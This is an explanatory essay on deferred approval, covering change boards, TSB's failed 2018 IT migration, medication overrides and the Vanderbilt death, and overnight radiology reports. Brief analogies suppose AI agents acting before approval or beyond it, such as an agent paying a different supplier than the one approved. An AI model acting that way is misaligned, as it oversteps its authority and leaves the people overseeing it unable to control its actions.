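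The best-known evidence against change advisory boards comes from DORA, a software delivery research programme that is now part of Google. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* reports that approval by a board or senior manager outside the team makes delivery worse, and that there is no evidence that such approval is linked to fewer failed changes. Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work* attributes the finding to *Accelerate* (2018), a book in which Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim analysed data from the State of DevOps reports of 2014 to 2017.

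Those reports drew on surveys of people who build and run software, who described their own organisations' practices and performance. Organisations that required outside approval took longer to get finished code into use, released changes less often and took longer to restore service after a failure. The share of changes that failed was about the same with or without outside approval.

The delay is expected, since the time measured includes waiting for approval. The result on failures matters more, because boards exist mainly to prevent failures. But the same respondents described both the approval process and the results, so those frustrated by a slow board may have described the results too negatively.

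British banks' own records also give reason to doubt the boards. A 2021 review of technology changes by the FCA, which regulates financial firms' conduct in Britain, found that change advisory boards had approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed, according to Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change*. The FCA suggested that the boards might work more like "flight control", which would mean coordinating changes instead of judging them. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes a passage from the review stating that some firms' boards had not rejected a single change in 2019.

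A board that never refuses a change may still improve the proposals it receives, because people who expect hard questions may fix or withdraw weak ones before the meeting.

### Why boards may help even if the failure rates match

Octopus Deploy, although it thinks boards mostly do harm, notes that companies sometimes introduce them after a series of failed releases. Firms with fragile systems may therefore be more likely to have a board, so comparing firms with and without one could hide a benefit.

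In an invented example, one firm processes card payments and another runs a newsletter website. Without a board, 20 of every 100 changes at the payments firm would fail, but its board cuts that to 10. The newsletter firm has a simpler system and no board, and 10 of every 100 changes fail there too. A survey of the two firms would show no link between having a board and the failure rate, although the board prevents half the failures at the payments firm.

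The share of failed changes also gives a misspelt menu the same weight as a day without card payments. In the British review, changes were the root cause of 7.4% of incidents that affected customers in 2019, but of 24% of those that firms classed as high severity. A board could prevent a few of the worst failures without noticeably lowering the overall rate.

A board can also cause failures. If it meets every two weeks, a team may save up ten changes and release them together, which makes a fault harder to trace. Developers may also build on a change while they wait for the meeting, which turns the board's decision into a deferred approval.

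Other evidence suggests that which changes go to a board matters more than whether a board exists. Forrester's *The New Change Management* reports that good change management is associated with much better availability, but that sending every change to a board, regardless of risk, is not. Regulation Tomorrow reports that in the British review, firms with longer-established governance arrangements had more successful changes. These are also correlations, and those firms may differ in other ways. The studies give a team good reason to keep routine changes away from a board, but they don't settle whether a board helps with a rare, very risky change. A better test would follow the same firm before and after it introduced a board, or compare changes just above and just below the risk level at which a board must review them.

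### TSB's plan, worked backwards from its end date

TSB separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but kept renting Lloyds' computer systems, which its contract allowed until 2024. It could leave earlier through a *carve-out*, in which another company would run a copy of the Lloyds platform, or by moving to a different platform. In June 2015, TSB's board confirmed that it preferred the carve-out. But the Spanish bank Sabadell was then buying TSB, and expected that moving it to a version of Sabadell's own platform by the end of 2017 would save about £160 million a year.

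The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2022) on its investigation of TSB quotes a paper describing the bank's plan as "designed back from the y/end 2017 deadline". Planners call this working from right to left, which means starting with the end date and fitting the tasks into the time available. Working from left to right means estimating the tasks first and seeing what date results. TSB's executives called the plan "aspirational" and intended to check it against detailed requirements later.

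The requirements filled about 150 documents, and a senior executive had to sign off each one. In March 2016, TSB's board committed people and money to the plan although the requirements were three months behind. The bank's internal auditors warned that it might have to redo infrastructure it had started before the requirements were final. Similarly, an AI agent that writes a checkout before anyone has approved the database tables may have to rewrite it.

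By September 2017, TSB could not be ready to move on 5 November as planned, and the board agreed to postpone. Executives admitted that the date had been "based on very little information" and had served as a "forcing mechanism" to make everyone work quickly. They wanted to set the next date only once, and with confidence. Nine days later, TSB announced publicly that it would move in the first quarter of 2018, although it had not finished the new plan.

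The new plan was optimistic. In September, an outside consultancy had used five months of results to calculate how long the bank would need to finish *user acceptance testing*, in which its own staff check that each function does what they need. At the current rate, the full set of tests would take 33 weeks, until May 2018, and a reduced set of 38,848 would take 23 weeks, until the end of February. TSB planned to pass 39,278 tests by the end of December, about 15 weeks after the consultancy's report, with an extra month for a few areas. The board approved this plan in October and, in the PRA's view, did not challenge it enough.

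TSB insisted throughout that it would not move until it was ready, and the first postponement supports that. But other commitments then built up around the new date. In January 2018, the bank learned that it had to move by June to keep its method of calculating how much capital it needed. In February, Sabadell told investors that TSB would move on 21 April.

### The testing TSB left undone

The October plan included safeguards against the problems of the first two years. When testing ran late again, TSB kept the April date and gave up parts of those safeguards.

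| What TSB had planned | What it did |
|---|---|
| Fewer kinds of test running at once | Ran several side by side into April |
| A clean trial of the data transfer before the dress rehearsals | Went ahead without one |
| A separate phase for repeating earlier tests | Dropped it, but repeated some tests during other work |
| Load tests of digital banking across both data centres | Tested one data centre |

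Running tests side by side saves time, but a repair made during one test can break something that has already passed another. Teams find these faults by repeating the earlier tests. TSB had no separate phase for this, and knew that it might therefore find more faults than usual after customers had started using the platform.

The decision to load-test only one data centre did the most identifiable harm. The platform was supposed to share customers between two centres, so that either could take over if the other failed. At a meeting on 28 February, TSB decided to test both under heavy load at the same time, but it later accepted a proposal from SABIS, Sabadell's IT subsidiary, to test only one. Testing both would have put cash machines out of service for three or four hours.

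The bank's IT staff considered this a purely technical matter. They made the decision outside the committee responsible for testing and didn't raise it with the board as a risk. They also wrongly assumed that the two centres had identical settings. After the launch, the system sometimes sent a customer who had logged in at one centre to the other, which had no record of the login.

The FCA's *Final Notice* (2022) concludes that the missing test would probably have revealed the fault. The PRA more cautiously calls its absence a lost opportunity to find some of the problems.

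The cash machines obstructed testing only because TSB had already moved them to the new platform. It had moved some services early, partly to prove that the platform worked, and had no separate copy of it for the tests. An independent review by the law firm Slaughter and May, which TSB commissioned and published, found that the need to protect live services "constrained the kinds of testing that could be done", as quoted by Tech Monitor. Work that depends on an unapproved item can therefore make that item harder to check as well as harder to refuse.

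### What the board knew when it said yes

On 10 April, the board agreed to give Lloyds formal notice, which would end TSB's right to a carve-out. Executives told the directors that they could not yet recommend going ahead. No department head had completed the statement confirming that their department was ready. The directors wanted an overall assessment of whether the bank had done enough testing, and the executives promised one for 18 April, the day of the final decision. TSB served the notice on 12 April, before the directors had received the assessment.

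The recommendation and its supporting evidence came to 972 pages. When the board met on 18 April, four of the twelve departmental statements were still missing, and eight functions that TSB considered essential still needed to pass their tests or have a workaround. The final report on load testing had arrived the previous afternoon. The board delegated the remaining decisions to a sub-committee, which gave permission to start on 19 April and to finish on 22 April.

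The directors asked questions and discussed the regulator's concerns about unfinished functions, and the bank's risk and audit teams supported going ahead. But some of those teams' earlier reviews had been narrow or out of date, and there is no sign that anyone specifically discussed this with the board at the important moments. SABIS's readiness letter and its suppliers' confirmations partly described work they still expected to finish.

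TSB (2019) defended the decision by citing nine successful dress rehearsals and early moves, a pilot with more than 1,600 employees, and assurances from executives and suppliers. It argued that none of this suggested how badly customers would be affected. That is a fair answer to the charge that the board ignored an obvious warning, but it is less convincing as a defence of the timetable, because the directors received important evidence too late to have anyone check it before the weekend.

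*TSB board 'lacked common sense' in lead-up to IT meltdown* (Williams, 2019) reports Slaughter and May's harsher view that the bank's technology chief had failed to alert management after an "ill-judged" assessment. Finextra's *TSB testing inadequate ahead of IT migration* reports that IBM, which TSB brought in after the launch, had seen no evidence of rigorous criteria for going live. TSB replied that these were early hypotheses after three days' work.

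According to an IBM account quoted in Computer Weekly, another bank ran several trial moves, reversed them and fixed the faults, then let staff and selected customers use the new system before everyone else. TSB moved most things in one weekend because a gradual move between two companies' systems would have been difficult and expensive, it believed Lloyds would resist one, and customers' accounts might have been split between platforms. But a gradual move would have given the board several smaller decisions, with some results from customers before each one.

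### The damage and the fines

TSB transferred the data correctly, but customers had trouble as soon as the new systems opened on the evening of 22 April. The next day, only about 10% of attempts to log in to internet banking succeeded. Nearly half of attempted payments on the mobile app failed, as did 59% of those through internet banking. People who phoned waited about 90 minutes, and most gave up. Branches had their own faults, as well as long queues.

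The worst problems with digital banking eased within a week or two, but the bank did not return to normal until 10 December. By April 2019, it had received 225,492 complaints and paid £32.7 million in redress. In 2022, the FCA fined it £29.75 million and the PRA fined it £18.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. The PRA's *Final Notice* to TSB's former chief information officer imposed a fine of £81,620.

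### When refusal was still affordable

TSB had several chances to say no, and most of them involved much less than abandoning the new platform.

| Decision | What a no would have meant |
|---|---|
| December 2015: prefer the new platform | Pursuing the carve-out |
| After 28 February 2018: test one data centre | Cash machines off for three or four hours |
| 10 April: give notice to Lloyds | A later date, with the carve-out still available |
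| 18 to 22 April: start and finish the move | A later date, but no carve-out |
| After 22 April | Repairs while customers used the platform |

The point of no return for customers came on the last weekend. Until then, they were still using the Lloyds platform, which worked. Once the transfer was complete, Lloyds' systems would stay available only briefly, and going back was practically impossible.

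Even on 18 April, a delay would probably have been manageable. TSB had agreed a back-up date in May, which would still have met the June deadline on capital. If TSB missed May as well, the PRA expected it to wait until at least August, so a second delay would have been much more serious. Staff were also under pressure, and another postponement would have been embarrassing after Sabadell's announcement.

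Redress and the two fines on the bank came to about £81 million, excluding the cost of repairing the systems. If the directors had thought there was a one-in-ten chance of losing that much, avoiding the risk would have been worth about £8 million, or about £3.3 million counting only redress. They had no such estimate, and people who have nearly finished a project tend to want to complete it, as in the aeroplane experiment.

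A delay would have helped only if TSB had used it well, though. Another month of testing only one data centre would not have revealed the faulty connection between the two. The least disruptive time for a useful refusal was the end of February or soon after, when somebody could have insisted on the full test and accepted a few hours without cash machines. The board had no chance to refuse because nobody had asked it to approve the reduced testing.

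### A late approval and a timely one

The shop's board meets on Monday to review Saturday's repair, after the checkout has been working for more than a day. The board can still decide whether to keep the new setting, though it can't undo the decision to act. If the engineer also switched off a fraud check to get payments moving, the board can have it switched back on that afternoon. Very little depends on the repair yet, and nobody has promised investors that the board will approve it.

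TSB's board decided before the move and had the power to stop it. But it received the evidence in the last few days, after the bank had given up the carve-out and the date was public. The board could have chosen May, but the executives had planned the work around approval in April and left no time to investigate a doubtful answer.

An emergency approval can also become a formality if the repair stays in place for months and other systems start to rely on it, and a scheduled approval can be a real decision if the reviewers see the test results early enough to ask for more testing. An auditor who only compared dates would flag the shop's repair but find nothing wrong at TSB, where every approval came before the change it allowed.

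## Medication orders checked by a pharmacist after the drug is taken

In US hospitals, a pharmacist normally checks a doctor's drug order before the patient receives the drug. When waiting would be dangerous, a nurse can take the drug out before this check, and the pharmacist then sees the order late or not at all. Giving a dose is a commit point because it cannot be undone. But many orders cover several doses, and a late check can still stop the remaining ones.

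### From the doctor's order to the patient

Suppose a doctor orders an antibiotic every eight hours for three days, which makes nine doses. The patient's kidneys work poorly, and the dose is too high for them. In a US hospital with electronic records, the order goes through these steps:

1. The doctor enters the order in a computer, which may warn about the dose or a duplicate drug.
2. A pharmacist compares the order with the patient's record, then approves it or contacts the doctor. This is called *order verification*.
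3. The drug becomes available under the patient's name in an *automated dispensing cabinet*, a computerised drug store on the ward.
4. A nurse takes the first dose from the cabinet.
5. At the bedside, the nurse scans the patient's barcode and the drug's, and gives the dose if both match the order.

The bedside scan can show that a nurse is holding the wrong drug, but not that the doctor ordered the wrong dose. For this reason, *Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System* (Shermock, Shermock and Schepel, 2023) calls order verification a crucial defence. In the example, the pharmacist is the last person whose job is to check that the dose is right for the patient's kidney function.

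US hospitals have pharmacists check every order in advance, except when the need is urgent or when the drug is given with a physician present, who can presumably judge the dose and respond if something goes wrong. Most Finnish hospitals have fewer pharmacists on the wards and check orders afterwards, so nurses can give a drug before anyone has verified the order. These hospitals review only some orders, such as those for high-risk drugs, and only from Monday to Friday. According to Shermock and colleagues, Helsinki University Hospital was the first in Finland able to start checking in advance, after it introduced a new records system between 2018 and 2021.

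### Taking a drug by override

In a US hospital, a nurse who can't wait for the pharmacist can use the drug cabinet's *override*, which unlocks additional drugs beyond those approved for the patient. The hospital chooses which drugs can be overridden. Shermock and colleagues give antidotes and the drugs needed to insert a breathing tube as typical examples. The override then appears in the patient's record so that staff can match it to a doctor's order. This is retrospective approval, much like the paperwork for an emergency IT change.

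An override can skip the doctor as well as the pharmacist. If a doctor has ordered the drug and the nurse takes it a few minutes before the pharmacist checks the order, one person has still approved it. But nurses sometimes take a drug because they expect a doctor to order it. In 2018, a vice-president of the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US drug safety organisation, described this as one of the big problems with cabinets. Such a nurse acts on the assumption that approval will follow, as an AI agent does under deferred approval.

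ISMP also defends the override, because staff in nearly every hospital with cabinets use it daily to get drugs when a delay would affect care. *Limit Use of ADC Overrides to Keep Patients Safe*, from the operating-room nurses' association AORN, reports ISMP's concern that staff too often treat overriding as a routine step. A hospital can need the override every day and still have nurses who use it when they could wait.

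Hospitals can easily count overrides, but the count doesn't show how many were justified. Suppose one ward has 50 overrides in 1,000 withdrawals, all during emergencies, and another has 20 in 1,000, all because the nurse was in a hurry. The second ward's practice is worse despite its lower count. To judge an override, somebody has to find out whether a doctor had ordered the drug and whether waiting would have harmed the patient.

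Jung, Walsh and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, reviewed 54 studies of dispensing cabinets, 23 of them from the US. One article they reviewed warns that frequent overrides outside emergencies contribute to medication errors. Jung and colleagues caution that hospitals differ too much in equipment and working methods for results from one to apply generally to others. An override rate from a hospital where a pharmacist answers within minutes would be a poor guide to the rate at one where nurses wait an hour.

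### How often pharmacists object

Pharmacists who check prescriptions before the drug is taken object to a noticeable share of them. *Implementation and evaluation of whole-course-based Internet Hospital Outpatient Pharmacy Services*, a study of an online service in western China, covers 552,121 prescriptions, of which pharmacists did not approve 81,152 (14.7%). The doctor then either confirmed the prescription or wrote a new one, so the share that changed must be lower.

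Some objections were probably to paperwork, because pharmacists at the service were expected to object to errors such as wrongly written diagnoses as well as to wrong doses. The patients were also at home, consulting a doctor online. Hospital patients are usually sicker and take more drugs, which gives doctors more chances to make a mistake, but doctors on a ward also see the patient and the test results. The Chinese figure is therefore only a rough guide to how often a hospital pharmacist would stop an order.

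The service's pharmacists checked every drug again when they dispensed it. From February 2020 to January 2023, this second check found six errors in the first, a rate of about one in 92,000 prescriptions. The rate may be this low because the first check was excellent, or because a pharmacist who knows that a colleague has already approved a prescription looks less closely. It also excludes any errors that both checks missed.

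### Reviewing the first of nine doses

How many doses a late review can still prevent depends on when it happens. If the pharmacist reviews the antibiotic order two hours after the first dose, the patient has already taken one dose, but the other eight can still be stopped. In the table, the patient takes the first dose at 6 p.m. on a Friday.

| Pharmacist reviews the order | Doses already given | Doses still to stop |
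|---|---|---|
| Before the first dose | 0 | 9 |
| Friday, 8 p.m. | 1 | 8 |
| Saturday, 8 a.m. | 2 | 7 |
| Monday, 8 a.m. | 8 | 1 |

Hospital pharmacists who review orders only on weekdays would catch this mistake with one dose left to give. The same schedule would work well for an order written on a Tuesday morning.

A late review on Friday evening can still change the patient's treatment because the second dose doesn't depend on the first. In the online shop, refusing the database design became harder with every hour of building. On the ward, stopping the antibiotic takes a call to the doctor and a new order, which is about as much work on Friday evening as on Sunday, though the benefit of stopping shrinks with each dose.

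Suppose that each excessive dose does 1 unit of harm and that changing the order takes effort worth half a unit. Refusal is then worthwhile as long as even one dose remains. If changing the order took effort worth 2 units, refusal would be worthwhile as long as at least three doses remained. A late refusal stops being worthwhile only near the end of the course, instead of after a few hours as in the shop.

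Some treatments are harder to reverse. A patient's body can adapt to a drug, so that stopping suddenly does harm. A doctor may also respond to the effects of the wrong dose by ordering a second drug, and somebody then has to reconsider both. These later decisions are dependent work, like the shop's checkout. Some doses may also do more harm than others. If the patient is allergic to the antibiotic, the first dose may do nearly all the harm, and the review at 8 p.m. comes too late to prevent a reaction. If the danger is kidney damage that builds up over days, stopping eight doses may prevent almost all of it.

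An agent can also deliver its work in instalments. If it sends customers a batch of invoices every morning for nine days, a manager who reads the first batch after it has gone out can't unsend it but can correct the other eight.

### Whether doctors listen after the first dose

These calculations assume that the doctor accepts the pharmacist's advice as readily after the first dose as before it. A search found no study comparing the two, and the assumption greatly affects the results. In a hypothetical hospital, doctors write 100 wrong orders, each for nine doses, and the pharmacist notices every one.

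| When the pharmacist objects | Doctors who agree | Wrong doses given |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first dose | 90% | 90 |
| After the first dose | 90% | 180 |
| After the first dose | 70% | 340 |
| Never | None | 900 |

Checking late adds 90 wrong doses if doctors remain equally willing to listen. If the share who agree also falls to 70%, that adds another 160. A hospital that checks late would then gain more from making sure doctors respond than from making the check an hour earlier. Even then, the late check prevents 560 of the 900 wrong doses.

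Agreement could be lower because the doctor may have gone home, and a colleague may hesitate to change an order that the patient seems to tolerate. Some of this hesitation would be sensible, since a first dose without a reaction is evidence against an allergy, though it doesn't show that the kidneys can cope with eight more doses. But stopping a drug discards very little work, so doctors have less reason to defend a first dose than a developer has to defend five finished pages.

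Nurses are more likely to give a drug before the check when the patient is very ill, so doctors might reject more late advice simply because those patients need the drug more. Comparing how often doctors accept early and late advice in ordinary practice therefore wouldn't show whether the timing itself matters. A fairer test would take routine orders with the same kind of fault and vary whether the pharmacist's message arrived before or after the first dose.

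### The case for not waiting

Checking an order first can delay a dose that the patient needs. Giving the first dose before the check does less harm on average when *d* is greater than *p* × *h*, where *d* is the harm from waiting, *p* is the share of orders that are wrong and *h* is the harm from a wrong first dose. If one order in ten is wrong, giving the dose first is less harmful when waiting would do more than a tenth of the harm of a wrong dose. A routine tablet can wait for the check, but a patient who has stopped breathing needs the drug immediately, even if the risk of a mistake is fairly high.

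The formula covers only the first dose and assumes that the pharmacist reviews the order before the next one. Without that review, the hospital would take the risk on all nine doses to save time on one. US hospitals use similar reasoning when they exempt urgent drugs, but they let staff decide what is urgent.

In *Nurses' perceptions of and satisfaction with the use of automated dispensing cabinets*, a survey at two specialist centres in Qatar, nurses found the usual time between an order and its appearance in the cabinet acceptable. But they also left 37 written comments that it was slow, especially for urgent drugs, which the hospital group's policy required within 30 minutes of the order, and 49 nurses disliked queueing at the cabinet. The survey recorded opinions and did not measure whether waiting harmed any patient.

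The pharmacist's check may not be the main cause of the wait. Nurses in Qatar also wanted more drugs in the cabinets, since a drug that isn't there has to come from the pharmacy even after a pharmacist has approved it. An Australian study in Jung and colleagues' review found that patients got their drugs sooner in a digital hospital with cabinets, electronic orders and barcode scanning than in a paper-based one. The comparison doesn't show how much each tool contributed, but it suggests a hospital can often save time without giving up the check.

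### The death at Vanderbilt

In December 2017, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville removed the wrong drug from a cabinet by override, and the patient died. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the main US public health insurance programmes, sent inspectors the following autumn. CMS's *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018) sets out the inspectors' findings beside the hospital's response.

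The patient, Charlene Murphey, was 75 and had come in with a brain bleed. By 26 December she was alert and improving, and staff took her to radiology for a full-body scan. She was claustrophobic and asked for something to calm her. Her doctor ordered Versed, a brand of the sedative midazolam.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:47 p.m. | The doctor's order for Versed enters the system |
| 2:49 p.m. | The pharmacy approves it |
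| 2:59 p.m. | The nurse takes vecuronium by override |
| 3:29 p.m. | Staff call the resuscitation team |

The nurse, RaDonda Vaught, was helping colleagues across the unit that day and training a new nurse. When she didn't find Versed among the patient's approved drugs, she switched to the override, typed "VE" and chose the first result. Because the cabinet searched by generic name, that result was vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing.

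Versed is a liquid that needs no mixing, but Vaught read the mixing instructions on the back of the vial without rechecking the name on the front. She gave the injection in radiology and left. Nobody monitored Murphey's breathing, and the camera in her room was not sharp enough to show it. A porter found her unresponsive, perhaps half an hour later. The team restarted her heart, but doctors suspected brain damage from lack of oxygen, and she died early the next morning. According to Michigan Public (2022), Vaught's lawyer later argued in court that there was "considerable debate" about whether the drug had killed her.

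The pharmacist's check had taken two minutes, and the approved sedative, midazolam, had been available for ten minutes when Vaught used the override. The approval covered only midazolam, but she went outside the list of approved drugs and took vecuronium, which no doctor had ordered for this patient and no pharmacist had reviewed. Similarly, an agent with a person's approval to pay one supplier could pay another if no software compared the payment with the approval.

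A later review could not have helped Murphey, because the order was for a single injection. Another nurse discovered the mistake by reading the label on the leftover vial, less than 15 minutes after Vaught handed it over. Vaught told the doctors at once. By then the team had resuscitated Murphey, and the discovery could only explain what had happened.

Vaught also had less need to hurry than it must have seemed. Radiology was busy, and its staff planned to send Murphey back to her ward if nobody could come to give her the sedative. A technician, expecting the sedative, had already injected the radioactive tracer for the scan, and sending Murphey back would have wasted this dependent work. But the tracer needs an hour to spread through the body, and about 30 minutes of that remained after Vaught's visit. Vaught could have used several of those minutes to ask a colleague why Versed wasn't on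 the list.

### How routine overrides had become

Vaught told the state nursing board that "overriding was something we did as part of our practice every day". She said Murphey's care alone had required at least 20 overrides in three days, according to NPR's *As a nurse faces prison for a deadly error, her colleagues worry*. She also said that a change to the hospital's records system was causing constant delays at the cabinets, and that Vanderbilt had told nurses to use overrides to get round them.

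Vaught was defending herself, but others supported parts of her account. KFF Health News' *In Nurse's Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears 'Heavy' Responsibility for Patient Death* reported that a former Vanderbilt nurse testified for the prosecution that all the hospital's nurses had delays in late 2017 and could use overrides to avoid them. Advisory Board (2022) reported that a nurse educator from the unit also said overrides were common. But the hospital's medication safety officer testified that staff had fixed the technical problems weeks before the death. Vanderbilt has neither confirmed nor denied that nurses widely used overrides to avoid delays.

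These accounts don't necessarily conflict. Nurses who learned to override during weeks of faults may have kept doing it after the faults were gone. If so, an exception made for a temporary problem became routine, as happened with Chromium's "to be reviewed" label.

Habit would also help explain why the warnings failed. The cabinet displayed a warning in a red box that overrides were for urgent orders. Prosecutors counted at least five warnings or pop-ups that Vaught missed or bypassed, and the vial's cap was marked as a paralysing agent. A nurse who sees similar messages many times a day may pay less attention to them, as Anthropic's testers seem to have done with permission prompts. But habit doesn't explain everything, since the warning on the cap was specific to a small group of dangerous drugs, and Vaught told the board that she had been distracted and complacent.

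Prosecutors treated the override as reckless, and in March 2022 a court convicted Vaught of gross neglect and negligent homicide. The state's health department had concluded that the hospital also bore heavy responsibility, but did not discipline it. Whether or not the verdict was right, punishing one nurse does little to fix a cabinet that offers a paralysing drug to anyone who types two letters. PSQH's *Safety Enhancements Every Hospital Must Consider* notes that Vanderbilt had classed the drug as high-risk but required no specific precaution before an override.

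### What changed afterwards

Vanderbilt took vecuronium off the override list on 1 March 2018, about nine weeks after the death. From then on, nurses could not get it from a cabinet until a pharmacist had reviewed an order. The hospital left a similar drug, rocuronium, on the list because doctors may need it immediately to insert a breathing tube. A group of the hospital's doctors, nurses, pharmacists and safety staff judged that patients faced more risk from going without it than from another possible mix-up.

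The inspectors found that the hospital had not added enough protection against the same mistake with other paralysing drugs, and that staff training had not begun until more than two months after the death. Becker's Hospital Review's *CMS threatens to terminate Vanderbilt's Medicare contract after fatal medication error* reports that CMS gave the hospital until 9 December 2018 to correct the problems or lose its Medicare agreement. CMS accepted a plan on 29 November, according to Nashville Medical News' *Vanderbilt Comments on Patient Error, CMS Corrective Action Plan* (2018).

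Under the plan, nurses could no longer find a paralysing drug on the override screen by typing its name. They had to type "PARA", for "paralysing agent", and the hospital put signs on the cabinets explaining this. The drug remained available in an emergency but was very hard to select by accident, because nobody looking for a sedative would type those letters. The hospital also required staff to monitor patients after giving them high-risk drugs, and senior nurses checked five patients' charts from each unit every week for three months.

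Vanderbilt planned to extend barcode scanning to radiology, which did not yet have it when Murphey died. A scan just before the injection compares the vial with the patient's orders, so it could have revealed that nobody had ordered vecuronium. The scan comes after any override but before the commit point, so a wrong drug can still go back in the cabinet.

By 2021, Vanderbilt University Medical Center (VUMC) was telling staff to limit overrides to urgent cases or those under a prescriber's direct oversight. Its target for the number of overrides was "undefined, keep as low as possible", and it was still tracking that number in its April 2023 safety measures. A low number is a reasonable aim for routine drugs, but pressure to reduce the total could make a nurse hesitate in an emergency. The hospital could avoid that by counting only the overrides that turned out not to be urgent, although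 someone would have to review them.

Cabinet makers responded by adding a setting that requires up to five letters for an override search. "VE" matches Versed, vecuronium and the heart drug verapamil, and "VER" still matches both Versed and verapamil. Two years after Murphey's death, a nurse at another hospital made this mistake, taking verapamil instead of Versed, and the patient survived. Not all hospitals have turned the setting on. KFF Health News found at least seven cases since Vaught's arrest in 2019 in which hospital staff searched with three letters or fewer and gave, or nearly gave, the wrong drug. The true number is almost certainly higher, because hospitals don't have to report most such mistakes.

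## Overnight scan reports confirmed the next morning

When someone arrives at a teaching hospital at two in the morning with a severe headache, a trainee radiologist may be the only specialist who reads the brain scan before other doctors act on it. A senior radiologist reads the scan hours later and confirms or changes the report, often after treatment has begun. This is deferred approval, like a pharmacist's review after the first dose. Hospitals record senior radiologists' disagreements with trainees' reports, which makes this one of the best-documented kinds of late review.

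### From the night scan to the final report

*Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* (Dean, Qadi and colleagues, 2026) describes the arrangement at Nottingham University Hospitals. A trainee writes a *preliminary report* on each emergency CT or MRI scan, and doctors use it to treat the patient overnight. The next morning, a senior radiologist reviews the scan and issues the *final report*. If a change affects treatment, the hospital alerts the doctors looking after the patient.

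In an example from *Clinical impact of diagnostic imaging discrepancy by radiology trainees*, a trainee reads a headache patient's scan as normal, and the emergency doctor sends the patient home. Up to 36 hours later, the senior radiologist finds bleeding in the brain, and the hospital has to bring the patient back.

The treatment is dependent work and, like the work in the online shop, can become harder to undo as the night goes on. But the treatment doesn't alter the scan, and correcting the report takes the radiologist about as long after an operation as before it. The radiologist decides only what the scan shows, and the treating doctors decide what to do about it. The shop's developer has to make both decisions with a single yes or no, so a late approval can hide that the developer noticed the flaw. A radiologist who finds a missed fracture records it even if nobody changes the treatment.

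### How often the senior disagrees

Dean and colleagues covered three weeks of night scans in 2022. *Factors Affecting Attending Agreement with Resident Early Readings of Computed Tomography* (Sistrom and Deitte, 2008) covered more than five years of head, neck and spine scans at a US teaching hospital. *Radiology resident preliminary reporting in an independent call* (Weinberg and colleagues, 2015) examined a much larger set of reports from a US county hospital, and *Understanding Radiology Discrepancies* examined CT scans in India.

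| Study | Scans | Major disagreement | Lesser disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean and colleagues | 993 | 1.8% | 12.7% |
| Sistrom and Deitte | 21,796 | 0.9% | 3.1% |
| Weinberg and colleagues | 416,413 | 1.7% | Not given |
| *Understanding Radiology Discrepancies* | 1,250 | 6% | 8% |

The rates vary partly because hospitals define "major" differently. At Nottingham it meant a missed critical finding. Another 3.8% of scans had a disagreement that could have affected treatment that night but was unlikely to do lasting harm. Of the 56 disagreements in these two groups, 45 were about something the trainee had not mentioned.

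### What happened to the patients

A disagreement between the two reports is usually called a *discrepancy*. *The Clinical Impact of Resident-attending Discrepancies in On-call Radiology Reporting* followed up 1,482 of them. In 661 cases (44.6%), the new report changed the patient's care, most often by leading to another scan, and 50 cases led to a procedure such as surgery. The 661 cases made up 0.62% of all the scans.

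*Patient recalls associated with resident-to-attending radiology report discrepancies* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2022) covers a hospital in Seoul that called back 759 of 171,419 people after they had gone home, because the senior radiologist's report differed from the trainee's. Of the 686 the researchers could follow, 147 needed admission. Forty had a delayed operation, one went into intensive care, and none died in hospital within 30 days.

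Patients were more likely to need admission if the final report took over nine hours (24.4%, compared with 17.2%). The delay may have let some of them get worse, but patients scanned at night may also have been sicker to begin with. Delayed operations and other serious outcomes were no more common when the report was late.

Serious harm seems rare elsewhere too. Dean and colleagues found no documented harm two years later among the Nottingham patients whose reports had changed. *Residents' reads reliable, study says* (Yee, 2007) reports that 6.9% of disagreements at another hospital had some negative effect on the patient and 0.3% had a significant one. But these studies could only follow up mistakes that a senior had noticed, because the hospital records an agreement when the trainee and the senior both miss a bleed.

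### Good trainees or deferential seniors

A low rate of disagreement could mean that trainees make few mistakes or that seniors notice few of them. In this invented example, two hospitals each scan 1,000 patients and record the same rate.

| | Trainees' mistakes | Seniors notice | Recorded disagreement | Mistakes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good trainees, careful seniors | 10 | 90% | 0.9% | 1 |
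| Weaker trainees, deferential seniors | 45 | 20% | 0.9% | 36 |

Sistrom and Deitte found that agreement with trainees' readings depended heavily on the senior. One senior agreed with 88.3% of the readings and another with 99.2%. The senior's identity accounted for 61% of the variation that their statistical model could explain, and the trainee's identity for 15%. The strictest senior read 8% of the scans but recorded 87 of the 187 significant disagreements. That senior may have been unusually careful or unusually fussy, but it's impossible to tell which from the records.

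Trainees' experience made little difference. In Weinberg and colleagues' data, major disagreements fell only from 1.8% to 1.5% between the third and fifth years after medical school, and Dean and colleagues found no reliable link with seniority. The rate would probably fall further if it mainly measured trainees' skill. But more experienced trainees may get harder scans, which would hide some of their improvement.

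Sistrom and Deitte also found that significant disagreements stayed at about three a month over the five years, while the monthly number of scans roughly doubled, judging by the trend they report. They took this as a sign that the trainees had improved as a group. It could also mean that busier seniors looked less closely, as reviewers may have done at the software company that doubled its output.

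### When the second reader can't see the first report

Researchers can test for deference by hiding the first report from the second reader, which they call *blinding*. For *Interobserver Agreement in the Interpretation of Outpatient Head CT Scans*, Guérin, Jamali and colleagues (2015) had two specialists at a Montreal hospital read each of 119 scans without seeing each other's reports. In 15.1% of cases, the two reports differed on whether an important finding was present or whether a known problem had changed. The researchers had expected about 5%, because ordinary checks of colleagues' work had found rates of 3% to 6%.

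They also cite a meta-analysis of CT studies that found major disagreement in 12.1% of scans when the second reader was blinded and in 2.0% when not. The gap is large, but the blinded figure could plausibly be anywhere from 4.4% to 29.4%, and the studies covered different scans and readers. Research studies also tend to include more abnormal scans, as *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* points out, and these give readers more to disagree about. The same paper mentions that radiologists' reluctance to criticise colleagues could also explain low rates in routine checks.

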